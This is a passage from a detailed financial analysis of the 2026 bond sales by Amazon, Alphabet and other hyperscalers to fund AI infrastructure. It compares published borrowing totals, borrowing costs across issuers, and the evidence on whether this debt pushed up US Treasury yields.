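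So far this is mostly a worry about the future. A rise of less than one percentage point in an index share is small, and it doesn't show that any European company has paid more to borrow. The market was also growing, with international bond sales in euros up nearly 50% in 2025, according to the central bank. Well-known American companies may also attract investors who would otherwise have bought no euro bonds. It is harder to dispute De Luca's other observation, that European pension and insurance savings are now helping to pay for American data centers.

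The two companies matter more in Switzerland, where the market is smaller. Wagner estimated that their bonds made up around 3.5% of the Swiss corporate index after one sale each. Bloomberg reported in February that corporate bond sales in francs could exceed CHF 25 billion in 2026, far above normal. Alphabet and Amazon together sold CHF 5.875 billion of bonds, which would be nearly a quarter of that total.

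In Canada the two companies borrowed C$28.5 billion between early May and late November, half of it in Amazon's record sale. Canadian companies competed with them for money from the same funds, and those that needed to borrow in the same weeks were probably affected most. But Alphabet still raised C$6 billion five months after Amazon's sale, so the earlier borrowing had not used up what Canadian lenders could provide. It is unclear whether this competition made borrowing more expensive for local companies.

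## The two sales within the technology industry's borrowing in 2026

Amazon sold about $98 billion of ordinary bonds in all currencies from January through November 2026, and Alphabet sold about $96 billion. Their share of the technology industry's borrowing depends on the total used, and published totals range from $159 billion to more than $680 billion. The totals cover different borrowers, kinds of debt and dates, but most are consistent after accounting for those differences.

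### Bonds sold by the five hyperscalers

The smallest totals cover only bonds issued by the five hyperscalers. The commonly cited figure was $159 billion in early June, and Bank of America put it at $194 billion in early July. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, gave $223 billion in early September, according to Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge, Raising Inflation*. The Chinese securities firm Tianfeng counted $228.8 billion for the year to 8 October, according to 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元，此前2018至2024年各年均未超过500亿美元* (2026).

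Each increase in the four totals matches bond sales by Amazon and Alphabet. Amazon raised about $10 billion in Canada in June and $25 billion in the United States in July, which accounts for the $35 billion difference between the first two totals. Alphabet added $29 billion in August, in US and Australian dollars, and Amazon's sterling sale in September added the last $5.8 billion. All four totals must therefore include bonds sold in foreign currencies.

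EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies in late November. The low end matches Tianfeng's October figure. Adding the bonds that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet sold between 29 October and 4 November to that figure gives almost exactly the high end. Alphabet then borrowed about $8 billion more in Asia and Canada, so the five had sold roughly $304 billion by the end of November.

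In the US market alone, the total stood at $182 billion on 29 October, up from $93.3 billion in 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). The all-currency total for that day was $72 billion higher. That difference equals the foreign borrowing of Amazon and Alphabet, so the other three hyperscalers apparently sold no foreign-currency bonds in 2026 until Meta did in November.

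On 30 November, Brill (2026), who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, wrote in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that Microsoft was the only major hyperscaler that had issued no debt that year. This was out of date, because Microsoft had sold $25 billion of debt on 29 October. The company figures in the article add up to $229 billion, so they evidently stop before that sale.

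### Totals for all AI borrowing

Bank of America's other July figure, $270 billion, adds the bonds of AI companies that aren't hyperscalers. If it includes the chipmaker Nvidia and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, which each sold $25 billion of bonds in June, they account for two thirds of the additional $76 billion. Bloomberg's total for the same week, about $335 billion, covers AI-related bonds worldwide and probably includes more data-center developers and borrowers outside the United States.

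AFP reports that the technology sector borrowed around $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026. An AI-generated summary above the article in The Straits Times mistakenly gives the period as "since 2024". The article mentions 2024 only as the year when such borrowing was close to nothing. Spreading the sum over 33 months instead of nine would cut the monthly pace of borrowing to about a quarter.

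Borrowers worldwide had issued $599 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by 29 November, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). Investment-grade borrowers issued most of it. The rest was high-yield bonds (from companies with ratings below investment grade), leveraged loans (to companies that already owe a lot) and private debt. June was the busiest month at $115 billion, followed by November at $80 billion. The total without November is $519 billion, so AFP's figure probably covers much the same debt.

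The Federal Reserve's count is higher, at more than $680 billion by October. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that it covers debt related to "advanced computing", including project finance and structured credit as well as ordinary company bonds. EconoTimes notes that the count includes public sales and those under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell unregistered bonds to large institutions, but leaves out another category of private placement. The $599 billion total includes private debt, so one can't treat it as part of the Federal Reserve's total.

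The table shows what share of each total came from the two summer sales, and what share came from all of Amazon's and Alphabet's bonds up to that date. Of the two summer sales, the July rows include only Amazon's.

| Total | Date | What it covers | The summer sales | All Amazon and Alphabet bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $159 billion | Early June | Five hyperscalers, all currencies | – | 69% |
| $194 billion | Early July | Five hyperscalers, all currencies | 13% | 74% |
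| $270 billion | Early July | AI-related bonds | 9% | 53% |
| $335 billion | 7 July | AI-related bonds worldwide | 7% | 43% |
| $223 billion | Early September | Five hyperscalers, all currencies | 22% | 78% |
| About $500 billion | End of September | Technology sector | 10% | 36% |
| $182 billion | 29 October | Five hyperscalers, US market | 27% | 59% |
| Over $680 billion | October | Advanced computing | 7% | 16% to 26% |
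| About $304 billion | End of November | Five hyperscalers, all currencies | 16% | 64% |
| $599 billion | 29 November | AI-related bonds, loans and private debt | 8% | 32% |

The Federal Reserve's row gives a range because its count may omit foreign-currency bonds. By early September, Amazon and Alphabet had sold more than three quarters of the hyperscalers' bonds. Their share then fell because Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together borrowed about $60 billion in one week.

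### Other large technology sales

The two summer sales were very large by historical standards but ordinary among the technology deals of 2026. Eight companies each sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in a single offering that year: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Salesforce and SpaceX. By Atkins's count, ten of the 21 largest investment-grade sales in history took place in 2026.

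Meta had set the pattern in October 2025 by selling $30 billion of bonds, which Quartz described as the largest investment-grade sale up to then that didn't pay for an acquisition. MUFG lists a final order book of $116 billion for Meta, presumably for this sale, since orders for Meta's next one, a $25 billion sale in April 2026, peaked at $96 billion.

Oracle began the technology industry's 2026 run of borrowing on 2 February. Orders for its $25 billion of notes peaked at more than $129 billion, the most for any investment-grade sale up to then, and $108 billion remained at the end, according to Informa Connect's *Brain and Brawn*. Even so, spreads on the longest notes widened by 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points within days, leaving investors who had bought them with a loss of roughly 2%.

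Microsoft's sale on 29 October was its first in the US investment-grade market for more than nine years. *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026) reported that the company was an exception among the hyperscalers because it expected to keep generating more cash than it spent until at least June 2027. *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reported that orders came to more than four times the amount on sale.

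Apple followed with a $7.5 billion bond sale on 5 November to add to its cash and repay debt, according to *Apple, Google, and Microsoft issue massive bond sales to fund AI expansion* (Mark, 2026). Despite that headline, neither purpose has much to do with AI, so Apple's bonds belong in a total for technology companies' debt but probably not in one for AI debt.

### Why Meta and Oracle pay more

Between July and November, all five hyperscalers sold notes due in 2046, so the coupons on those notes are easy to compare. The figures for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle come from *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026).

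| Borrower | S&P rating | Date of sale | Coupon on notes due 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AA | 7 July | 6.00% |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 6 August | 6.25% |
| Microsoft | AAA | 29 October | 6.15% |
| Oracle | BBB- | 2 November | 8.65% |
| Meta | AA- | 3 November | 7.35% |

Treasury yields rose by about 0.3 percentage points between July and late October, so Amazon would have paid more if it had sold its bonds in the autumn. That increase is small compared with the gap between Oracle's and Microsoft's borrowing costs. Oracle pays $25 million a year more than Microsoft on $1 billion of 20-year notes.

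Oracle has S&P's lowest investment-grade rating, one step above "junk". Another downgrade could lead many funds that limit their lower-rated holdings to sell, and buyers want payment for that risk as well as for the risk of default. The banks initially offered the longest notes in Oracle's $10 billion sale at a spread of about 3.6 points, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026). EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reported that Oracle also raised $10 billion that day by selling new shares at 11% below the stock's previous closing price.

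Ratings explain much less of Meta's cost. Its AA- is only one step below Amazon's rating, yet Meta paid 1.2 percentage points more than Microsoft had paid five days earlier. Meta's free cash flow had just turned negative, at minus $2.1 billion for the quarter, and S&P had changed its outlook for the company from stable to negative, according to *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (정, 2026). A negative outlook means S&P may lower the rating, and investors seem to have charged Meta as if S&P had already lowered it.

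Prices for credit default swaps, which insure a lender against default, followed the same order. In late October, insuring $10 million of Meta's debt cost about $116,000 a year, compared with $275,000 for Oracle's, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026).

Meta's $12.5 billion data-center bond of July had a different weakness. In project finance, the borrower is usually a separate company that owns one site and little else, and it repays its lenders from the rent. Unlike lenders to Meta itself, who have a claim on its whole advertising business, project lenders depend on the builders finishing on time and on the terms of the lease. If the tenant leaves, they have to find another one for a very specialized building. Project bonds are also harder to sell quickly.

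The Straits Times reported in October that even Meta had to offer more than 7% a year, and that riskier cloud companies paid above 9%. The 7% probably refers to the project bond, because Meta's own 30-year notes from April would have yielded only just over 6%. According to Brill, investors in such projects had begun to ask for faster repayment, stronger leases, more collateral and finished buildings. Amazon's and Alphabet's summer notes offered none of these protections, and their buyers accepted lower yields because each company as a whole owed them the money.

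### Cover ratios and spreads from February to November

The next table lists the hyperscalers' dollar bond sales in 2026. The figures for Meta's November sale come from 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). The 30-year spreads for Amazon in March, Meta in April and Alphabet in August are estimates.

| Date | Borrower | Amount | Cover ratio at the peak | 30-year spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
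| 2 February | Oracle | $25 billion | 5.2 | – |
| 9 February | Alphabet | $20 billion | about 5 | 0.83 points |
| 10 March | Amazon | $37 billion | 3.4 | about 1.05 points |
| April | Meta | $25 billion | 3.8 | about 1.3 points |
| 7 July | Amazon | $25 billion | 2.5 | 1.10 points |
| 6 August | Alphabet | $25 billion | 4.6 | about 1.18 points |
| 29 October | Microsoft | $25 billion | more than 4 | 0.95 points |
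| 3 November | Meta | $15 billion | 3.9 | 2.20 points |

The average cover ratio is about 4. Amazon's July sale has the lowest of the eight, and Alphabet's August sale has the highest since February. The ratios for the last two sales were close to average, so the orders alone are not evidence that investors had grown much more cautious by November.

Spreads show investors' caution more clearly. Meta's cover ratio was almost the same in November as in April, but the company had to pay nearly 0.9 percentage points more over Treasuries to achieve it. Alphabet had also kept orders high in August by offering more yield.

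Meta's first euro sale also shows that the borrower paying more can attract more orders. On 4 November, investors ordered a record €53 billion of its notes, almost six times the €9 billion on sale. Two days earlier, orders for Alphabet's notes had reached 2.9 times the amount on sale. Yet lenders plainly preferred Alphabet as a borrower, because Meta paid 1.4 times as much, as Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*. Meta's coupons ranged from 4.3% to 6.4%, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*.

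The two $25 billion sales, in July and August, came after hyperscalers' spreads had generally risen and before they split between strong and weak borrowers. From March to August, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet all paid spreads of roughly 1.05 to 1.3 percentage points on 30-year notes. In the week from 29 October, Microsoft paid 0.95 points and Meta 2.20. Amazon and Alphabet sold no ordinary dollar notes that autumn, so the table can't show exactly what they would have paid. But Microsoft's opening spread on 40-year notes, 1.35 points, matched the level of similar Alphabet and Amazon bonds, according to InternetUA. That is close to the 1.25 and 1.30 points those two companies had paid in the summer, which suggests that investors still grouped them with the stronger borrowers.

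Even Microsoft, the strongest borrower, paid more than it would have at the start of the year. Its rating is better than Alphabet's, but its 30-year spread in October was wider than Alphabet's in February. Atkins reported that Microsoft's older bonds due in 2057 traded at 0.74 percentage points over Treasuries that week, 0.15 wider than at the start of October, and that the new notes offered another 0.21. That suggests a concession about as large as Amazon's in July, though the comparison is rough because the older bonds have a much lower coupon. In January the average concession across the investment-grade market was about 0.01 points, according to Informa Connect.

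Little of this change reached the rest of the corporate bond market. The average investment-grade spread was still below 0.80 points in late November, according to Brill, whose firm may own hyperscalers' bonds. The Federal Reserve also said in its November report that investment-grade spreads had changed little since the spring. Lenders had become warier mainly of technology companies with large spending plans.

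### Technology's share of the bond market

Estimates of AI's share of new corporate bonds are fairly close. In The Straits Times, Chris Della Fave of the fundraising adviser Post Oak Group put it at 25% of all corporate issuance, up from 4% two years earlier. 樊 reported a Federal Reserve figure of about 31% for 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Federal Reserve compares advanced-computing debt only with investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies. Banks sell many bonds, and excluding them raises the percentage, so the two estimates may describe the same amount of borrowing.

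The fund manager Vontobel gives a third figure, about 30% for 2025, before most of the boom. It is based on net issuance, which is new bonds minus bonds repaid. Technology companies had little old debt to repay, so their share of net issuance is larger than their share of gross issuance.

AI's share of all bonds outstanding is smaller, because the total includes decades of earlier borrowing. Quartz reported that by October 2025 AI-related debt had reached $1.2 trillion, or 14% of the US investment-grade market, and had overtaken the debt of American banks. A year later the Federal Reserve estimated the public debt related to advanced computing at a little more than $1.1 trillion. Since the debt can't have shrunk during a year of record borrowing, the earlier estimate must use a wider definition. It probably counts all the bonds of any company with a strong link to AI, including those sold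 before the boom.

American companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds between January and August, according to SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. Amazon's and Alphabet's two summer sales, which totaled $50 billion, made up only 2.6% of that. All the dollar bonds the two companies sold through the end of August made up 5.6%.

Hyperscalers and data-center developers had together sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). That was under 6% of the $6.61 trillion that governments, banks and companies raised worldwide, but about a third of the increase over the previous year. Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer.

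### Forecasts for 2027

Goldman Sachs expects the technology sector to borrow $1.2 trillion in 2027, about twice as much as in 2026. In March, Quartz reported, Bank of America raised its 2026 borrowing forecast for the five hyperscalers from $140 billion to $175 billion, but by the bank's July count they had already passed that figure with half the year left.

Invesco's cash-flow forecast makes $1.2 trillion look high for the hyperscalers alone. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. They also have few old bonds to replace in 2027, when the maturities Moltzen lists for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle total about $15 billion.

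However, companies can borrow more than their cash shortfall. Amazon had sold $98 billion of bonds by November, although its free cash flow over the latest 12 months was negative $42 billion. It was also investing in OpenAI and may have wanted to keep more cash in reserve. If the five companies together borrowed in the same proportion in 2027, a $200 billion shortfall would lead to more than $450 billion of new bonds.

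The other $750 billion in Goldman's forecast would have to come from chipmakers, data-center developers, smaller cloud companies and the rest of the technology sector. Many of them have weaker credit than Amazon or Alphabet, and such borrowers were already paying much more by autumn 2026. Whether borrowing reaches $1.2 trillion therefore depends heavily on how much investors will lend to companies like Oracle, and at what price. Brill thinks the hyperscalers' borrowing needs could start to fall in 2028 if their spending grows more slowly and the new data centers bring in the expected revenue.

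## Whether the borrowing raised US interest rates

The yield on the 10-year Treasury reached 5.34% around 1 October 2026, up from about 4.2% in early February, and some analysts attribute part of the increase to AI borrowing. The borrowing probably raised Treasury yields, but only slightly, and most of the increase has other causes.

The 30-year yield reached 5.69% at about the same time, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). That article and The Straits Times described the 10-year yield as the highest since 2002. This fits the Treasury's daily figures, in which the previous peak was 5.26% in June 2007.

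Yields then eased, and on 21 October the 10-year Treasury yielded 5.11% and the 30-year 5.41% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Treasury Yields Diverge as Investors Weigh AI Funding Risks*, 2026). They were still high in late November, when the Bank of England described government bond yields in several advanced economies as near two-decade highs. In early December, economists at the Dutch bank ING expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by another quarter point within days (Knightley, Garvey and Turner, *Fed to return to hiking and signal more for 2027*, 2026).

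### How company bonds can affect Treasury yields

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, told The Straits Times that an investor who would otherwise buy a Treasury "might decide to buy Microsoft" instead. The government then has to offer a higher yield to sell the same amount of debt. The competition is most direct for long bonds. According to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*, a large 30-year tranche from Amazon or Alphabet is sold to the same pension funds and insurers that buy 30-year Treasuries.

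Hedging adds to the upward pressure on yields. A fund may want the extra yield on Amazon's notes but not the risk that interest rates will rise, so it buys the notes and sells Treasuries of similar maturity. If rates rise, its gain on the Treasuries offsets its loss on the notes. A company planning a bond sale can also sell Treasuries beforehand to protect itself against a rise in yields, then buy them back when the banks price its bonds. The company's hedge pushes yields up for only a few days, while a fund may keep its hedge for as long as it owns the notes.

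Investors have to absorb the interest-rate risk of new bonds, which the market calls duration. A 30-year bond loses almost twice as much value as a 10-year note when yields rise by the same amount, so $1 billion of 30-year bonds carries about as much risk as $1.8 billion of 10-year notes. To add up bonds of different maturities, economists convert them all into 10-year equivalents.

Some AI borrowing adds duration to the market even though no one issues a long-term bond. A data-center developer may take out a floating-rate loan and then enter a swap with a bank, paying a fixed rate for ten years and receiving a floating one. The bank then has the same interest-rate exposure as the owner of a 10-year note, and usually passes it on to someone else in the market. Srini Ramaswamy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated that such swaps added about $50 billion in 10-year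 equivalents in a single quarter, according to Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*.

Hyperscaler bonds and Treasuries compete more directly when investors see them as similar. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that spreads on many hyperscaler bonds have widened since the autumn of 2025, which makes those bonds a poorer substitute for Treasuries. MSCI adds that the volume of AI debt alone could still push up all yields.

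BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* reports that 30-year Treasury yields and the spreads on 30-year hyperscaler bonds rose together from late June. Spreads would have narrowed if investors had simply come to prefer technology bonds to Treasuries. Investors wanted more yield on both kinds of long debt, as one would expect when there is more of it to buy, although fear of inflation alone could have raised Treasury yields.

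### The days of the two sales

Bank of America told clients that Amazon's July sale helped lift the 10-year Treasury yield by eight basis points that day, Gerut reported. That was the whole day's rise, and the sale may not have been the only cause. On the day of Alphabet's sale, yields rose by three to four basis points, and part of that rise followed the report that the Federal Reserve might raise rates in September.

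A study of many bond sales is more reliable evidence than yield changes on either day. Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia of AMRO, a research body that monitors East Asian economies, examined 14 bond sales by the five hyperscalers between January 2023 and October 2026, leaving out two announcements that coincided with major economic data. The 10-year Treasury yield rose by 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026).

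The paper describes its sample as small. If the 10-year yield normally moves by about six basis points a day, chance alone would move the average of 14 days by about 1.6, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from one to seven basis points. Amazon's eight basis points are just above that range. A surprise sale should have a larger effect than one investors expect, so Amazon's may have caused more than the average, but probably not all eight.

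Lu and Xia also split the rise in long-term yields into changes in the short-term rates that investors expect over the life of the bond and changes in the term premium, the extra return they want for tying up money at a fixed rate. The term premium rose by 2.5 basis points, while expected short-term rates showed no clear change. In a separate split, the real yield (the yield after expected inflation) rose by 3.1 basis points and expected inflation hardly moved.

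The higher term premium is consistent with investors wanting compensation for absorbing more long-term debt. The real yield may also have risen for another reason. Investors learn from a $25 billion bond offering that a company plans to invest heavily, and heavy investment raises the return savers can demand. Part of the 3.8 points may therefore be a response to the data centers rather than the bonds.

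The timing of sales may exaggerate the effect. Banks prefer to sell bonds on days when investors feel confident, and on those days money tends to leave Treasuries anyway. Amazon's sale in March, for example, came just as fears about the war with Iran were easing. However, investors often see a large sale coming, so Treasury yields may rise before the announcement, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

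Yields barely moved on settlement days, when buyers hand over their cash. That suggests the rise comes from news and hedging rather than from investors selling Treasuries to pay for their new notes. Research from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, also found that the effect of a single sale is short-lived. A brief rise still costs the borrower money, because the banks set the coupon that same afternoon, but it can't explain why yields were more than a percentage point higher in October than in February.

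### The size of the borrowing

A lasting effect on rates would have to come from the total amount of debt. Over the first three quarters of 2026, the five hyperscalers sold about $160 billion of dollar bonds, by AMRO's count. That is about a fifth of the $800 billion of 10-, 20- and 30-year Treasuries sold in the same period, but the comparison leaves out the government's shorter notes, which also carry interest-rate risk.

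The share is smaller when all maturities are counted in 10-year equivalents. In February the Dallas Fed (2026) converted a typical Wall Street forecast of $300 billion of investment-grade AI bonds for the year to as much as $360 billion in 10-year equivalents, about an eighth of what the Treasury would supply. By June, Ramaswamy estimated the share at roughly 15%, which he told BNN Bloomberg (2026) was "a huge number".

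The two summer sales look small on this scale. Each had roughly the same interest-rate risk as $25 billion of 10-year Treasury notes, because its long and short tranches average out. The Dallas Fed's figures imply that the Treasury supplies close to $2.9 trillion in 10-year equivalents a year, so each sale equaled about three days of government supply.

| Comparison | AI or hyperscaler debt | Treasury debt | Ratio |
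|---|---|---|---|
| Long bonds sold, January to September | $160 billion | $800 billion | 20% |
| Forecast supply for 2026, in 10-year equivalents | $360 billion | about $2.9 trillion | 12.5% |
| The two summer sales, in 10-year equivalents | about $50 billion | about $2.9 trillion | 1.7% |

These ratios understate AI's share of net new debt, because much of what the Treasury sells replaces maturing bonds, while nearly all of the technology companies' bonds added to their debt. But the technology sector's total borrowing in the first nine months, about $500 billion, equaled less than 2% of the more than $30 trillion in Treasury debt outstanding.

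ING's strategists attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-dated yields to AI, The News International reported, but only about a quarter of that fifth to the extra corporate debt. They attributed most of the rest of AI's share to expectations that AI would make the economy more productive, which raises the return on investment and so the real yield. If those proportions hold for the rise of about 1.17 percentage points between early February and 1 October, AI accounts for about 0.23 percentage points, and AI debt for only about 0.06.

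The AMRO study could imply a higher figure. If each of the six hyperscaler sales from February to August had permanently raised yields by 3.8 basis points, the total would also be about 23 basis points, all of it from bond sales. That is probably too high, because the BIS found that such effects fade.

An extra six basis points would add $15 million a year to the interest on $25 billion of new bonds. The full 1.17 percentage points add about $290 million. Inflation and government borrowing therefore mattered far more to Amazon's and Alphabet's interest costs than their own industry's pressure on Treasuries.

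### When yields rose

If hyperscaler bonds were the main cause, yields should have risen most when the companies were selling them. The next table compares yields with bond sales. The yields for February and July are estimates from the coupons and spreads on Alphabet's and Amazon's ten-year notes.

| Date in 2026 | 10-year Treasury yield | Change | Dollar bonds the five hyperscalers sold since the previous date |
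|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | about 4.17% | – | – |
| 7 July | about 4.50% | +0.33 points | $87 billion |
| 6 August | about 4.65% | +0.15 points | $25 billion |
| 1 October | 5.34% | +0.69 points | none |
| 21 October | 5.11% | −0.23 points | none |

More than half of the increase in yields came in the eight weeks after Alphabet's sale, when none of the five sold a dollar bond. Smaller AI companies kept borrowing, as did Amazon and Alphabet in other currencies, but there was no matching surge in bond supply.

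Investors may have been reacting to bonds they expected later. Alphabet had just raised its spending forecast, and a bond that matures in 2056 should be cheaper today if investors expect many similar bonds next year. This explanation is hard to test because it could account for a rise in yields at almost any time.

Robin Brooks, an economist who blames government deficits for high long-term yields, used the fall in AI shares in early November as a natural experiment. He reasoned that if AI was pushing up long-term yields, they should fall when investors start to doubt that companies can build so many data centers. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks 2026) examines the 10-year yield starting ten years from now, which can be calculated from today's 10- and 20-year yields. If those are 5.0% and 5.4%, for example, the yield for the second decade must be about 5.8%. This distant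 yield did not fall that week.

But two-year and 10-year yields did fall, and the 10-year yield is the one that had passed 5.3%. The episode is also a poor test of how bond supply affects yields. Microsoft, Oracle and Meta borrowed about $60 billion in the week starting 29 October, so supply was unusually heavy while shares were falling. A lower share price can also lead a company to sell more bonds, because issuing shares becomes more expensive. The episode is better evidence that expectations of AI-driven growth weren't keeping yields on the longest-term debt high.

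### Inflation, deficits and central banks

Oracle and Alphabet had already sold $45 billion of bonds in a single month when government bond yields reached their lowest of the year in late February, just before the war with Iran. By 10 September, the average 10-year yield in the United States, Germany, Japan, France and Britain had risen by a percentage point, according to *Why are yields rising?* (Rangvid, 2026). The war raised energy prices and inflation in all five countries, so it is a much more natural explanation for the rise in Germany and Japan than bonds that American technology companies sell mostly in dollars.

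Central banks usually respond to inflation by raising short-term rates, and long yields rise in anticipation. The bond manager PIMCO argued around June that the increase in yields since late February reflected changed expectations of central bank policy far more than any term premium due to AI. The jump from August to October fits that view fairly well, because investors had expected rate increases since the summer.

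Energy prices explain only part of the rise in yields, which had been rising since 2023, long before the war. Rangvid attributes a key part of this longer rise to investors' worries about government deficits and debt. These worries raise the term premium on long bonds. A fiscal problem would last longer than an oil shock.

Brooks reached a similar conclusion from national accounts in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026). Every dollar one part of the economy borrows has to come from another part or from abroad. American companies outside finance turned from net savers into net borrowers in the technology boom of the early 2000s, but Brooks showed that they were still net savers in the first quarter of 2026, while the government was borrowing heavily.

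However, his data end before the main change, because Alphabet's and Amazon's free cash flow turned negative only after March. The national accounts also do not account for maturity. A company that sells a 40-year bond and keeps the cash in short-term deposits has not reduced its net saving, but the market must absorb 40 years of interest-rate risk.

In *The Dalio fallacy* (2026), the investor and writer Eric Lonergan argues that the deficit explanation has little evidence behind it outside the euro area, and points to Japan instead. Japan's economy hardly grew in cash terms from the late 1990s until 2021, and its 30-year bonds yielded close to zero. Since then it has grown by more than 3% a year, and those bonds now yield about 4%. Japanese investors can now earn a decent return at home, so they have less reason to own foreign bonds.

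The US Treasury's actions suggest that the supply of long debt mattered to some degree. In August it announced larger purchases of its own long-dated bonds, only two weeks after publishing its plans for the quarter. It said the increase was meant to make the market more liquid, but ING (2026) suspected it was a response to the persistent rise in long yields. Investors were still willing to buy long bonds, though. At a $13 billion auction of 20-year bonds on 21 October, they bid for 2.73 times the amount on sale, EconoTimes reported.

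Hedge funds made the Treasury market less stable. They held 7% of all Treasuries at the end of 2025, according to The Straits Times, and their share has fallen since. That stake was worth about $2 trillion, so even a modest reduction could exceed all the bonds the hyperscalers sold in the US. But hedge funds often pair their Treasuries with an opposite bet in the futures market, and closing both sides doesn't necessarily keep yields higher for long. Their selling therefore explains sudden jumps in yields better than a rise over seven months.

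AI investment can also raise yields by adding to growth and inflation, and this effect would have been much the same if Amazon had paid for its data centers from savings. Christopher Wood of Jefferies estimated that AI investment produced nearly 48% of US economic growth in the year to June, Free Press Journal reported. He thinks the spending is inflationary for now because it uses so much electricity, equipment and construction. Stronger growth and higher inflation both give the Federal Reserve a reason to raise rates.

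### What official bodies said

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned in late September that "the risk of a sharper correction persists" in share prices. It estimated that about $450 billion of AI-related debt had been sold worldwide by early September, more than double the total for 2025. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the BBC a few days later that investors were pricing every AI company as a winner, and that not every company had won in earlier booms (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*).

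In November the committee went further, saying in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI investment was increasing the demand for capital and "may be contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates". This is a cautious version of the claim that the borrowing raised yields, and it concerns the investment as much as the bonds. The committee attributed the rise in British government yields mainly to higher expected central bank rates, and said fiscal and political worries played a larger role in France.

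The Bank of England's main concern was how closely AI financing now ties companies and lenders together. When a separate project company borrows against a hyperscaler's lease or guarantee, the debt doesn't appear in the hyperscaler's accounts as ordinary borrowing, but the hyperscaler may have to pay if the project fails. The Bank put the hyperscalers' total debts and commitments of this kind at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their bond sales for the year, just over $305 billion, are less than a tenth of that.

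Other institutions raised the same concern. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a BIS bulletin from October, pointed to the growing use of long-term debt and complex arrangements outside company accounts. Hyperscalers sold about 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds in 2026, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to International Monetary Fund figures reported in *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (The Culled Criterion, 2026), an article from a partly AI-written news site. The Bank of England's figure is 8%. The Federal Reserve found in November that investment-grade spreads had hardly changed, which suggests that lenders to most companies weren't yet charging for this risk.

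### Whether trouble at Oracle could spread

Oracle is the usual example of how a crisis might begin. It has about $125 billion of debt and shrinking cash reserves, and a huge New Mexico data center it is involved with may be late. Malek told The Straits Times that if Oracle couldn't pay for something, trouble with its debt "could trigger contagion" across AI finance.

Trouble at Oracle could spread in several ways. Funds that had to sell its bonds after a downgrade might also sell other technology bonds to raise cash or reduce their exposure to AI. Banks and private lenders could refuse new loans to data-center developers, leaving buildings unfinished. Many AI companies also depend on the same few customers. If Oracle got into difficulty because an AI developer failed to pay for computing power, other cloud companies would probably lose revenue too.

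John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson gave the opposite view in City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market*. "If AI blows up, it will be bad for their equity," he said of companies such as Alphabet and Meta, but he expected their credit to remain "very solid". Lenders are paid before shareholders, so a fall in expected profits can halve the share price while interest payments remain safe. Lloyd said this around the start of the year, when the companies owed much less.

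Events in the autumn mostly support Lloyd. Microsoft still borrowed far more cheaply than Oracle, and foreign lenders kept buying Alphabet's bonds after its shares fell. When companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week in November, the Bank of England saw little effect on broader markets. But Oracle could still borrow throughout, and a missed payment would be a much harder test. Meta's high borrowing costs also show that a good rating doesn't protect a company completely.

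A crisis in AI would probably lower Treasury yields at first. George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank thinks investors are too convinced that AI debt drives yields up, according to Wallstreetcn, and that they underestimate the chance of an accident, a failed share offering or disappointing revenue, any of which would hurt the dollar and support bonds. Investors would seek safety, companies would cancel data centers, and the Federal Reserve would have less reason to raise rates.

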